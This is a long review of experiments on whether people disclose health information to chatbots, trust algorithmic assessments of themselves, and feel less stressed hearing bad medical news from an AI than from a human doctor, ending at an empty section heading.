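Alsaad and colleagues expected people to be less inhibited about their mental health with a chatbot, but found no sign of this. They asked 373 people recruited online to imagine a consultation that began with the patient feeling disconnected from friends and family. Everyone read the same exchange, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group saw it as a smartphone chat with "MindGuideBot", labelled as an AI, and another saw it as a smartphone chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe". A third group saw no phone and imagined sitting with the doctor in person.

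The participants then rated how uninhibited they would feel and how willing they would be to disclose private mental health information. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they had chatted with a machine-based agent.

| Imagined source | Willingness to disclose | Feeling uninhibited | "I chatted with a machine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 4.78 | 4.76 | 3.10 |
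| Doctor, by computer | 4.23 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 | 4.44 | 5.92 |

According to the abstract, people were significantly less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but that holds only for the comparison with a doctor in person. The chatbot and the doctor who chatted by phone used the same words in the same channel, so comparing them isolates the effect of the machine. That difference, 0.37, was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.09 to 0.83), so the chatbot may have deterred disclosure or made no difference. People were reliably less willing to disclose to the doctor by phone chat than in person, which suggests that much of the apparent reluctance towards the chatbot was reluctance to disclose by typing into a phone.

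The last column makes even this comparison hard to interpret. People who had supposedly chatted with Dr. Doe gave an average of 5.12 when asked whether they had chatted with a machine, well above the midpoint of 4. Some may have thought the doctor was a bot, while others may have taken "machine-based" to mean a conversation held through a machine. If many did think they were chatting with a bot, the experiment partly compared one chatbot with another, and would have missed a difference that a convincing doctor might have produced.

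Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people distrust medical AI, worry about their data or find its sympathy inauthentic. They did not measure privacy concerns or perceived risk, so these remain guesses. This was also a vignette study, so nobody disclosed anything, and most participants probably did not have the problem they were imagining.

### Why the findings conflict

On average across the available experiments, people seem to disclose as much to a machine as to a human. Zhou and colleagues included only studies with closely matched human and machine partners, and nine of these measured disclosure. The pooled effect was 0.03, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.21, and the data fitted "no difference" about 11 times better than a difference. This is one of the firmer null results in their review, and it makes a large general advantage or disadvantage for machines unlikely.

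The near-zero average in Zhou and colleagues need not contradict Weisband and Kiesler. Weisband and Kiesler's studies mostly compared a person with a form that did not respond, whereas the machines in the newer studies took the same part in the interaction as the human did. Much of the computer's earlier advantage may have come from its not responding. Zhou and colleagues also included only healthy adults, and Weisband and Kiesler had found the largest effects among patients. An average near zero could also mean that machines increase disclosure in some situations and reduce it in others. The nine results did not vary significantly more than chance would predict, but with so few studies that is only weak evidence against this possibility.

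The difference between real and imagined disclosure can't explain the whole conflict. *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), from the University of Würzburg, describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache and of flu-like symptoms, believing that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read them. The reports were simulated, but people did have to write them. Those meant for the chatbot were about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6 for a doctor. The chatbot reports were also less useful for judging how urgently the writer needed care, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

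These participants had little to gain from a reader who would not judge them, because few people are ashamed of a headache. The Würzburg researchers suspect that people expect an AI to match them to a standard pattern and ignore what is particular to their case. Or people may simply make less effort for a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026), 492 people had text conversations designed to build friendship quickly. They felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI, and the researchers think this was probably because they were less motivated to engage. The students Vu and colleagues tutored also described themselves as less sociable with the supposed AI.

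A study of everyday conversation with chatbots had a similar result. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, participants had short chats with two chatbots, one they knew was a chatbot and one they believed was human. They disclosed more to the supposed human, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that people in his earlier work had also tended to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting.

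What people disclose to a machine at a first meeting may not be typical. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) had people who care for a sick or elderly relative or friend talk to a robot called Pepper ten times over five weeks. The carers disclosed more as the weeks went by. The study had no human listener for comparison, so they might have opened up to a human in the same way. But nearly every experiment that compares machines with humans uses a single short session, when the machine is least familiar.

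**Stigma.** People might give a machine a franker but less detailed account, because admitting to something shameful takes courage but few words, while describing a headache well takes some care. The lower fear of judgement in the 2014 experiment is consistent with greater frankness, and the shorter reports in Würzburg are consistent with less detail. Alsaad and colleagues' results don't fit so well. Hearing voices is among the more stigmatised symptoms, yet people did not expect to be more open with a chatbot. Their predictions may be poor guides to what they would do, however. None of these experiments tested the idea directly by varying only how shameful the subject was. The relief may also depend on the person. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people with more social anxiety felt less anxious when they knew they would be talking to a robot rather than a human.

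Giving a machine interviewer a face could reduce disclosure if people disclose more when they don't feel watched, but the evidence is mixed. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a short review of conversational interfaces, cites an experiment by Pickard and Roster in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated figure or a human interviewer. Gratch and colleagues mention a study that followed people over time, in which those who dealt with a virtual human gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, while those who used a text system became more candid. But *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023) compared chatbots with different kinds of figure and found signs that a human one led people to disclose more, and in more depth. A face may make people feel both watched and listened to, and which effect is stronger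 could depend on the design. The presence of a face can't explain the 2014 result, because both groups in that study saw the same animated woman.

A machine's lack of judgment does little to reassure someone who fears that an employer or insurer will see their answers. In the second military study, serving members reported an average of 0.16 PTSD symptoms and veterans reported 1.27, although the researchers assured both groups of confidentiality. Lucas and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that serving members were less willing to report symptoms. Serving members may also have had fewer symptoms, but they had more to lose if confidentiality was broken.

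People who use chatbots seem to make a similar distinction. In a survey for *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a project on sexual health, respondents were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that could identify them. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who used AI models to help with a mental health condition. Many took their own steps to protect their privacy, and they valued being able to decide how fast to reveal things. Beliefs about machines also matter. Cox cites an experiment by Sundar and Kim in which people who believed more strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy were more likely to give a machine personal information. The same chatbot could therefore reassure one patient and alarm another, which would pull the average effect towards zero.

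People are less careful in conversation than their stated preferences suggest. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and oversharing was common. Letting some participants revise their transcripts afterwards with an AI's help reduced identifying information without making the interviews less useful to the researchers. A medical assessment can't easily offer the same protection, because the result has to reach a particular patient and the answers usually stay in that patient's file. In this respect, it resembles the official military form more than the confidential interviews in which soldiers reported the most symptoms.

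## Whether people believe a machine's assessment of them

An assessment does a patient little good if she dismisses the result, however frank she has been. Most of the evidence on whether people believe a machine's assessment of them is indirect. Researchers have rarely asked people this question. They have mostly asked whether people prefer advice from a machine or a human, or measured how much each kind of advice changes people's minds.

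### Aversion, appreciation and over-reliance

Algorithm aversion is preferring or trusting human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is at least as good. Algorithm appreciation is preferring or trusting an algorithm's judgement over a human's. Both terms describe a comparison on a particular task, not a general attitude towards AI. A woman who resents what AI is doing to her profession may still trust software to read her mammogram. A patient who chooses a doctor over a program that performs worse is not showing algorithm aversion.

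Over-reliance means trusting a machine more than its accuracy deserves, such as by following it when it is wrong. One of the best-known experiments on algorithm appreciation shows that people can prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's and still use it too little.

### What happens after a machine makes a mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In most of the paper's five studies, participants used real application data from business school students to predict how well each student had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. The model made errors, but its forecasts correlated with the students' results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants'. Participants then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the correct answers, some saw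 how their own forecasts turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither.

Watching the model make forecasts reduced people's confidence in it. In the first study, with 361 participants, those who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own, larger errors did not reliably reduce people's confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still generally less likely to bet on it than people who had never watched it.

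These studies show how people react to errors. Other researchers often cite them as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but participants who had not seen any forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The finding about errors is hard to apply to medicine because patients rarely see a track record. A patient gets one result and may not learn for years whether it was right.

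An unwelcome assessment could have a similar effect, though. An employee who is sure she had a good year will see a poor automated rating as a mistake. If people forgive machines less readily than humans, she may lose faith in the software faster than she would in a manager who gave the same rating. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, because the forecasts in their studies were not about the participants.

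### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how much people use advice. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The measure, weight on advice, is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway to the advice, a weight of 0.5.

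In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people (effect size 0.42). People also favored the algorithm when predicting song rankings and how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues then asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to favor the human advice.

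This was appreciation without over-reliance. The advice was nearly perfect, and people still moved less than halfway towards it.

These results may not carry over to personal feedback, partly because the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Someone who receives a diagnosis or a performance rating usually already has an opinion about her own health or work.

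The humans in these experiments were ordinary participants, whereas the alternative to a diagnostic program is normally a doctor. This difference matters. In Zehnle and colleagues' online results, where negative numbers mean a preference for the human, the average was −0.27 when researchers compared AI with a human expert and 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert.

### Uniqueness neglect

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI provider than from a human one, and were willing to pay less for it. They argue that this is due to uniqueness neglect, people's worry that a machine will overlook what is special about their characteristics and circumstances.

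Several of their studies support this explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI only supported a decision made by a human.

This worry matters for diagnoses because a diagnosis assigns a person to a category. Sometimes the patient is right to object, for instance if she has a rare combination of illnesses that is missing from the software's data. But nearly everyone can think of something that sets them apart, so anyone who doesn't want the result to be true can raise the same objection. Doctors also assign patients to categories, though patients may notice it less. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, traced people's reluctance to use medical AI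 partly to the difficulty of understanding algorithms and partly to a mistaken belief that they understand how human doctors decide.

Two other researchers reanalysed some of the 2019 data and concluded that people preferred the human only when both providers had performed equally well, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. People weigh their reluctance against other considerations, such as cost and accuracy. A patient could worry about being a special case and still accept the machine's result because she knows that it is right more often than her doctor.

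### The same medical advice under three labels

The most direct evidence on medical advice comes from Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*). They showed people short written exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but the label attributed them to a doctor, an AI, or both together.

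In the first study, of 1,050 people, those who saw the AI label rated the advice as less reliable (effect size 0.28) and less empathetic (0.27) than those who saw the doctor label, but just as easy to understand. A second study of 1,230 people in the UK had the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI (at least 0.31). These effects are small. The label also made little difference to people's curiosity about the service that had supposedly produced the answers. When Reis and colleagues offered a link to it, 19.3% of the doctor group and 18.5% of the AI group saved the link.

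People rated advice from an AI and a doctor together as no more reliable than advice from an AI alone. This seems to contradict the finding by Longoni and colleagues that resistance to AI disappears when a human makes the decision. But in the second study by Reis and colleagues, an AI wrote the answer and a doctor revised it, whereas in the study by Longoni and colleagues, the doctor made the decision with support from the AI. People may care more about who makes the decision than about whether a doctor took part.

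Even a doctor who is in charge may lose some trust by using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor described in one of several ways. The doctor's average competence rating was 3.66 when the description mentioned AI for diagnosis, compared with 3.85 when it did not mention AI. The average trustworthiness ratings were 3.62 and 3.88, respectively. People were also less willing to make an appointment when the description mentioned AI for diagnosis, but none of them was judging an actual diagnosis.

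The experiments by Reis and colleagues also raise a problem for the uniqueness explanation. Participants read about other people's questions, and Longoni and colleagues had found that people did not resist AI care when it was for somebody else. Participants may have imagined themselves as the patient, or doubted the AI for another reason, such as its accuracy. None of the advice they read was bad news.

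### Vague reports that seem personal

Researchers have mostly looked for ways to make people trust algorithms more. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 32 experiments on such methods and found a small average benefit (0.23). Changing the setting of the interaction worked best (0.55). One method they consider promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, though this doesn't make the algorithm more accurate.

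People can also believe an assessment too readily. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later gave each of them the same report, presented as an individual one. He had taken much of the text from an astrology book. The students rated the report's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. People tend to accept vague statements that fit almost everybody, such as "You are sometimes too self-critical," as accurate descriptions of themselves. Later researchers found that people also accept such reports when they believe a computer produced them.

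People who worry that a machine will miss what is special about them (uniqueness neglect) may still accept a text that could describe anyone, if they believe it is about them in particular. Forer's students believed this of their report, and Longoni and colleagues found that resistance to an AI's care disappeared when they described the care as personalised. In both cases, people may have been responding to the impression of individual attention, which a machine can easily give without any extra knowledge of the person.

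The effect calls for caution with any study that measures belief by asking "How accurate is this description of you?" A chatbot that tells someone she often feels pressure to meet other people's expectations will probably score well. That score is weak evidence of how she would receive bad news, because the descriptions in such studies are usually mild or flattering, whereas a diagnosis of leukaemia is specific and unwelcome.

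### Why the reviews reach different averages

Several teams have pooled experiments on AI aversion and appreciation, and their results look inconsistent. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI (effect size 0.27, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans (−0.50, 95% interval −0.63 to −0.37).

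The team's supplementary results split the second figure into three. The table gives the averages after Qin and colleagues removed eight extreme results.

| | Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | Personal treatment seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The upper right cell is the most relevant to medicine. In that cell, people preferred a human even though they thought the AI was more capable, but the figure comes from only 14 samples. How emotional a task is seems to matter less. When the team sorted tasks by how much emotion they involved, people showed no clear preference for emotional tasks at which they considered AI more capable (0.18, from −0.08 to 0.43).

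Zehnle and colleagues' average of −0.21 comes from a similar number of effect sizes, but it combines tasks that Qin and colleagues kept apart. The effects vary so much that, according to the same online results, the true effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78, a range that includes both a strong preference for humans and a strong preference for AI. For healthcare alone, the average was −0.19 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

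In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) found an even smaller average preference for humans (−0.15) across 287 effect sizes. With other features of the AI and the task held constant, acceptance was 0.48 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans, though only 21 of the effect sizes involved such an AI. Acceptance was 0.34 lower when the AI acted by itself instead of advising a person, and 0.23 lower when the task involved sensitive personal data. Both reductions apply to a program that makes a diagnosis alone.

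A fourth meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separated bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Decision-makers preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Someone who has just received a diagnosis is a decision-maker with a lot at stake, so bystander studies may underestimate her resistance to AI advice. Reis and colleagues found a bias against AI among people who were nearly bystanders, so the distinction doesn't explain every result.

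The reviews also contradict each other on some points. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, but Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted worst to robots (−0.83, from 13 effect sizes). Li and colleagues found more aversion when studies measured behaviour instead of attitudes, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less. The teams selected different studies and classified them differently, so neither point is settled.

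Attitudes have also been changing. Zehnle and colleagues found that people's judgements of matters such as competence, the kind of response closest to belief, averaged −0.31 in studies from 2015 to 2019. From 2020 the average was 0.02, or practically no difference. Qin and colleagues included no articles published after 2022, so their results mostly describe attitudes from before people regularly talked to chatbots. If people have since come to see AI as more capable, more tasks will have moved into the top row of the table. People would then be readier to believe a machine about routine measurements, but little might change where they want personal treatment.

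### A blood test, a depression assessment and a terminal prognosis

The two conditions Qin and colleagues propose can be applied to particular results, with some guesswork about how people see each task.

A cholesterol test probably meets both conditions. Most people would accept that a machine measures cholesterol better than a person could, and they have no reason to want the measurement tailored to them, so they will probably believe the result. They are more likely to doubt software that uses the result to recommend a drug, because they may feel that their diet or family history makes their case different.

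An assessment of depression probably meets neither condition. Whether poor sleep and low mood amount to an illness depends partly on what has been happening in a person's life, and many people would doubt that a machine can understand this. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an account of the research by Qin and colleagues, lists therapy and medical diagnosis among the areas where people resist AI because they think a human is better at recognising their circumstances. But some assessments only add up questionnaire answers, and a patient could accept that her score is 17 while rejecting the conclusion that she is depressed.

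A terminal prognosis is harder to classify. It is a forecast, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted human health and behaviour about 10% better than people on average. A patient who knows this might consider the machine more capable. But she wants to know how long she herself will live, which puts the task in the upper right cell, where people preferred humans.

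Her doubts about the machine's figure may also be reasonable. If the median survival for her illness is eight months, half of patients live longer. She can believe the statistic and still hope to be in that half, and a researcher who asked only "Do you expect to live longer than this?" could mistake her hope for disbelief. The same would be true if a doctor had given her the figure.

In all three cases, the framework predicts which source people would prefer, not whether they would believe it. A patient may strongly prefer to hear from a doctor that she is dying, yet have no doubt that the software's prognosis is right. How comfortable patients say they are with AI is different from both preference and belief.

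### Whether people discount bad results more from a machine

People have a motive to doubt bad results about themselves from any source. To test whether they doubt a machine's more, researchers would have to give people good or bad results about themselves, attribute each at random to a human or a machine, and ask how accurate the results are. Suppose people rate the accuracy of a doctor's good results at 6 out of 7 and bad results at 5, but rate a machine's at 5.5 and 3.5. They trust the machine less in both cases, but bad news lowers its rating by two points and the doctor's by only one. The extra point is the added distrust of bad news from a machine. None of the experiments on choosing advisers can measure it, because the choice comes before any verdict or concerns somebody else's case.

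People may discount bad feedback even more when it comes from a machine. They can object that the machine overlooks what is unique about them (uniqueness neglect), or that nobody can see how it reached its verdict. It is also less awkward to dismiss a chatbot than to tell a doctor that she is wrong. On the other hand, people who think machines are objective might find a machine's bad result harder to dismiss, because they can't attribute it to personal dislike.

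The closest evidence comes from *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment that compared advice labelled as coming from a nurse with advice from two AI sources. People found the nurse more credible, but the source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. They were more sceptical of counterintuitive advice, especially when the risk was high, and seemed to judge the nurse and the AI by much the same standard. This suggests that people find an unexpected assessment less credible whoever gives it. But advice can be unexpected without being distressing, and a smoker who hears that her cough is serious may find the news both dreadful and entirely plausible.

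Other findings suggest that people may sometimes be more receptive to a machine than to a human. In Hoorn and Winter's rough comparison, people were more willing to comply with treatment after hearing bad health news from a robot than from a human. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found that travellers' aversion to AI weakened or reversed in very embarrassing situations. However, those travellers were reacting to a service, and someone who prefers a machine for an embarrassing test may still refuse to believe a positive result.

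There is no good evidence yet on whether people discount bad results more when a machine gives them than when a person does. Researchers could test this with a disappointing score on a memory test rather than a frightening false diagnosis, provided they told participants afterwards that the score was made up.

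## Stress when medical bad news comes from a machine

Who delivers a diagnosis may affect how upset a patient is, even when patients are equally sure that the diagnosis is right. In the most direct test of this for medical news, a simulated consultation by Mayer and colleagues, people who thought their physician was an AI reported less stress than people who dealt with a human. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they assumed that a machine would seem impersonal.

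### A staged diagnosis of Huntington's disease

The bad news was a positive genetic test for Huntington's disease, a rare inherited disease that gradually destroys nerve cells in the brain. The team chose this disease because a test can detect it decades before the first symptoms, so a healthy volunteer could plausibly receive a positive result. The volunteers knew from the start that they were role-playing and that nobody would test their genes.

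Each volunteer had two conversations with the physician. In the first, the physician described a new screening procedure and said that the volunteer's saliva indicated a one-in-three chance of having the disease. After a break of five to ten minutes, the physician reported that a genetic test on the saliva was positive. Both conversations covered the symptoms, when they tend to begin, how the disease progresses, the treatment options and the likely effects on the volunteer's life. The physician also checked the volunteer's family tree for signs of the disease. This was the only part that differed between volunteers, and it was meant to draw them into the role.

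The team randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. Forty-five sat across a table from a physician in a white coat, and 39 spoke to one by video call. Another 39 exchanged typed messages with a supposed AI physician, shown as a still picture, and 40 spoke with an animated version of the same figure. Three male researchers played the human physicians and secretly operated both machines, as in other Wizard of Oz studies. They picked lines from a prepared script and typed their own when a volunteer asked something unexpected. Colleagues checked the consultations afterwards, and the team excluded from the analysis anyone who received less than 80% of the scripted information.

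Everyone therefore got much the same content. But even with a script, a person's face and voice can show concern in ways that an animated figure or a line of text can't.

### The stress ratings and the hormone samples

Right after the second conversation, the volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how stressful and how challenging they had found the situation. The stress score is the average of the two ratings, so it partly measures how demanding the conversation was, not only how upsetting. They also rated how strongly they had felt, at any point, that they might really have the disease, and answered questions about what the physician had told them.

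| Physician | Stress | Felt they might have the disease | Multiple-choice answers correct | Open answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, in person | 63.3 | 47.9 | 93% | 43% |
| Human, by video | 63.7 | 45.3 | 96% | 41% |
| AI chatbot | 51.1 | 45.0 | 86% | 39% |
| AI avatar | 53.0 | 31.9 | 94% | 43% |

The stress scores differed across the four groups by more than chance would easily explain. However, when the researchers compared the groups two at a time and corrected for making six comparisons, no pair differed reliably. A clear difference, with an effect size of 0.46, appeared only when they combined the two human groups and compared them with the two AI groups combined. They call this step exploratory, which is a reason to want a repetition, but they had grounds for dividing the data this way because their original prediction was about humans and AI.

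The groups who spoke to a doctor in person and by video call gave almost identical ratings, although Mayer and colleagues cite earlier work in which talking to a doctor by telephone or video reduced stress. Distance alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why the AI groups were calmer. The fairest comparison is between the video call and the avatar, because both groups spoke aloud to a figure on a screen. The avatar group scored 10.7 points lower, an effect size of about 0.4, but the avatar also looked and sounded less real than a man on a video call.

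The volunteers gave five saliva samples, the first before the first conversation and the last just before they went home. Cortisol fell in all four groups, and faster in the AI groups. It dropped by about 8% per sample with the human physicians and about 11% with the supposed AI, if the team's statistical model measures time in samples, as seems likely. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, smoking, caffeine and other things that affect cortisol.

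The experiment can't show that a machine prevents a hormonal reaction to bad news, because the news didn't produce one on average. Cortisol usually peaks 21 to 40 minutes after a stressful task begins, according to Dickerson and Kemeny, so the later samples had a fair chance of catching a rise. But average cortisol didn't rise, even among people who had just heard from a doctor that they had a fatal disease. More probably, people arrived tense and relaxed sooner with the AI. This would fit a study of real consultations, cited by Mayer and colleagues, in which patients' bodily arousal fell during the first phase of hearing the news, perhaps because the waiting was over.

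### Whether people took the machine less seriously

The results give some support to the objection that people don't get very upset about a diagnosis from a machine they don't take seriously. People who felt more strongly that they might have the disease also reported more stress, and this feeling was weaker in the AI groups (an average of 38.3) than in the human groups (46.7). However, that difference could be due to chance, and nearly all of it came from the avatar group.

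The published regression can be used to check how much this matters, because it reports how much stress rose in each group for each extra point on the question about having the disease. Those slopes and the group averages together give the expected stress for people who answered that question the same way but had different physicians. The table shows it for people who never felt they might have the disease (0), the average volunteer (43) and people who felt it strongly (80).

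| Physician | Extra stress per point | Expected stress at 0 | At 43 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, in person | 0.52 | 38 | 61 | 80 |
| Human, by video | 0.38 | 46 | 63 | 77 |
| AI chatbot | 0.34 | 36 | 50 | 63 |
| AI avatar | 0.16 | 48 | 55 | 61 |

The news felt less real to the AI groups, but that accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in stress between them and the human groups. When the feeling of being ill is held equal at 43, the AI groups still score about 9 points lower than the human groups, compared with 11.45 points lower in the raw averages.

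In the outer columns, the human and AI groups have the same average among people who never felt they might have the disease, but differ by about 17 points among those who felt it strongly. The machine therefore seems to have made the most difference to the people who took the news most seriously, which is the reverse of what the objection implies. This is only suggestive, because only the avatar's slope differed reliably from the in-person slope, and few people in the avatar group can have scored near 80.

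In Mayer and colleagues' results, stress rose with credibility in both groups, but much less steeply in the avatar group. The in-person slope is 0.52 and the avatar slope is 0.36 lower, which leaves 0.16. Their discussion is therefore wrong to describe the avatar group as showing a reversed effect, with more stress when the situation was less credible.

The chatbot group is better evidence against the objection. Its members felt about as strongly as the people on the video call that they might have the disease (45.0 and 45.3), but reported 12.6 points less stress.

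These numbers leave one version of the objection open. The question was about the disease, not the physician, so someone could have been frightened by the words "Huntington's disease" and still have thought little of the chatbot as a doctor. The team did not measure trust in medical AI. It is also uncertain which reaction caused the other, because people answered both questions afterwards. Someone whose heart was pounding may have concluded from this that the news had felt real.

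### Being watched while hearing the news

Laboratory experiments strongly support Mayer and colleagues' own explanation, anxiety about being evaluated, at least for people who have to perform. In the experiments that Dickerson and Kemeny pooled, tasks raised cortisol more when somebody could judge the performance (average effect size 0.67) than when nobody could (0.15). Performing for a live audience had a stronger effect than being recorded on video.

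In performance tasks, judgement alone raised cortisol by 0.35, lack of control alone by 0.32, and the two together by 0.92. Patients cannot control a diagnosis, whoever delivers it. If a consultation worked like these tasks, replacing the doctor with a machine would therefore remove the judgement and much of the stress.

But a consultation differs from these tasks in two ways. A patient who hears a diagnosis mainly listens, and passive tasks such as watching a film did not raise cortisol in the pooled experiments (−0.07). A doctor explaining a disease is also very different from a panel of expressionless judges. Either difference could explain why cortisol did not rise even in the groups with a human physician.

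A weaker version of this explanation fits the data better. In the experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt evaluated during their speech. The average was 5.2 for those who faced the critical panel, 2.7 for those who spoke alone, and 4.1 for those who shared the room with an assistant who ignored them. This last group therefore felt noticeably evaluated, even though their cortisol did not rise. A polite physician could likewise make people self-conscious enough to report more stress, but not enough to raise their cortisol.

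Ratings and cortisol also gave different results in *Aurally impressed, yet not more stressed*, a study of job interviews in virtual reality. Self-rated stress rose both in people who had a demanding interview and in people who only had to read aloud in front of the virtual committee, but cortisol rose only in the interview group. The researchers suggest that cortisol may respond more specifically to social threat, while ratings reflect many kinds of stress. If so, the stress ratings in the Huntington's experiment could reflect things besides judgement, and Mayer and colleagues did not ask their volunteers whether they had felt judged. The account is plausible, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed.

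It also assumes that people don't feel judged by machines, but they sometimes do. *Stress Reactivity to the Trier Social Stress Test* (Helminen, Morton and colleagues, 2021) compared studies that used virtual judges with conventional studies whose participants were similar in age and sex. The average effect on cortisol was 0.61 with virtual judges and 0.79 with real ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Self-reported stress rose about as much with virtual judges as with real ones.

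Those virtual judges generally looked like people, but Turner-Cobb, Asif and colleagues (2019), in *Use of a non-human robot audience to induce stress reactivity*, replaced the panel with three robots on a life-size screen. The researchers had filmed a small humanoid robot while operating it like a puppet, so that it fidgeted, stared and looked away as if bored, as human judges do. Nineteen people gave a job-interview speech to the robots and then counted down from 1,022 in steps of 13. Their cortisol rose between the end of preparation and the sample taken after the test, but by much less than it usually does with human panels. Afterwards, six said the test had not been stressful, nine said only the tasks had been, and four said the robots had stressed them too.

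This is weak evidence that robots can make people feel judged. There was no comparison group, so the arithmetic alone may have caused the rise, and a researcher sat in the room throughout. Perhaps more importantly, participants were told before the test that the interview panel would be "operating via avatars" from a room along the corridor, so they could reasonably have supposed that people were controlling the robots.

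If a machine can make people feel judged, its role probably matters as much as the fact that it is a machine. The robots were there to assess the speaker, whereas the supposed AI physician only explained a result. An AI that tells someone how badly she performed is closer in role to the robots, so the lower stress in the Huntington's experiment may not extend to that kind of news.

### A robot doctor on film

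Hoorn and Winter offer a different reason why bad news might be easier to hear from a machine. A human doctor has feelings too, and a patient may spend effort coping with the doctor's sorry face when she needs all her attention for the news. With a robot, she has only her own emotions to manage and needn't be embarrassed if she cries. This explanation differs from the one based on judgement because it applies even when the doctor plainly thinks no worse of the patient.

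Hoorn and Winter based the idea on the surprising results of their comparison between a robot and a human doctor, and did not test it. They had 134 people watch a video of about a minute and a half in which a robot called Alice told the viewer that tests had found Bekhterev's disease, a chronic rheumatic illness. They compared these people's ratings with those that 115 people had given a filmed human doctor, with the same scripts, in the earlier study by other researchers. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

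| Rating | Robot doctor | Human doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The message | 4.99 | 3.55 |
| The doctor | 4.11 | 3.57 |
| Intention to follow the treatment | 5.61 | 5.28 |

The robot had a large lead for the message but only a small one for intention to follow the treatment. The difference in intention was only just significant in a conventional test, and in a Bayesian analysis the same data were about as compatible with no difference as with a difference. People were also stating what they intended to do about a disease they did not have. The evidence for the abstract's claim that a robot "compelled more compliance" is therefore weak.

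The researchers also varied the wording of the diagnosis. Some viewers heard that their results were "bad" or "not good", and others heard that the same results were "good" or "not bad". Whether the script focused on good or bad outcomes affected people's opinion of the message when it came from the human doctor, but made almost no difference when it came from the robot, perhaps because people don't expect a robot to soften the truth or hide what it thinks.

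Viewers gave the robot an average of about 2.8 out of 7 for warm and friendly feelings and about 4.3 for coldness and distance. These ratings seem to contradict Hoorn and Winter's conclusion that people found the robot involving and not cold. Viewers apparently preferred how the robot put things without feeling close to it, although there are no such ratings of the human doctor for comparison.

Nobody in this study rated their stress, so it can't confirm the finding from the Huntington's experiment. But its results make it less likely that people are simply appalled to hear a diagnosis from a machine. Even so, Hoorn and Winter think a human should probably deliver severe diagnoses such as cancer, while a robot might be adequate for minor ailments such as a skin condition.

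### What people remembered

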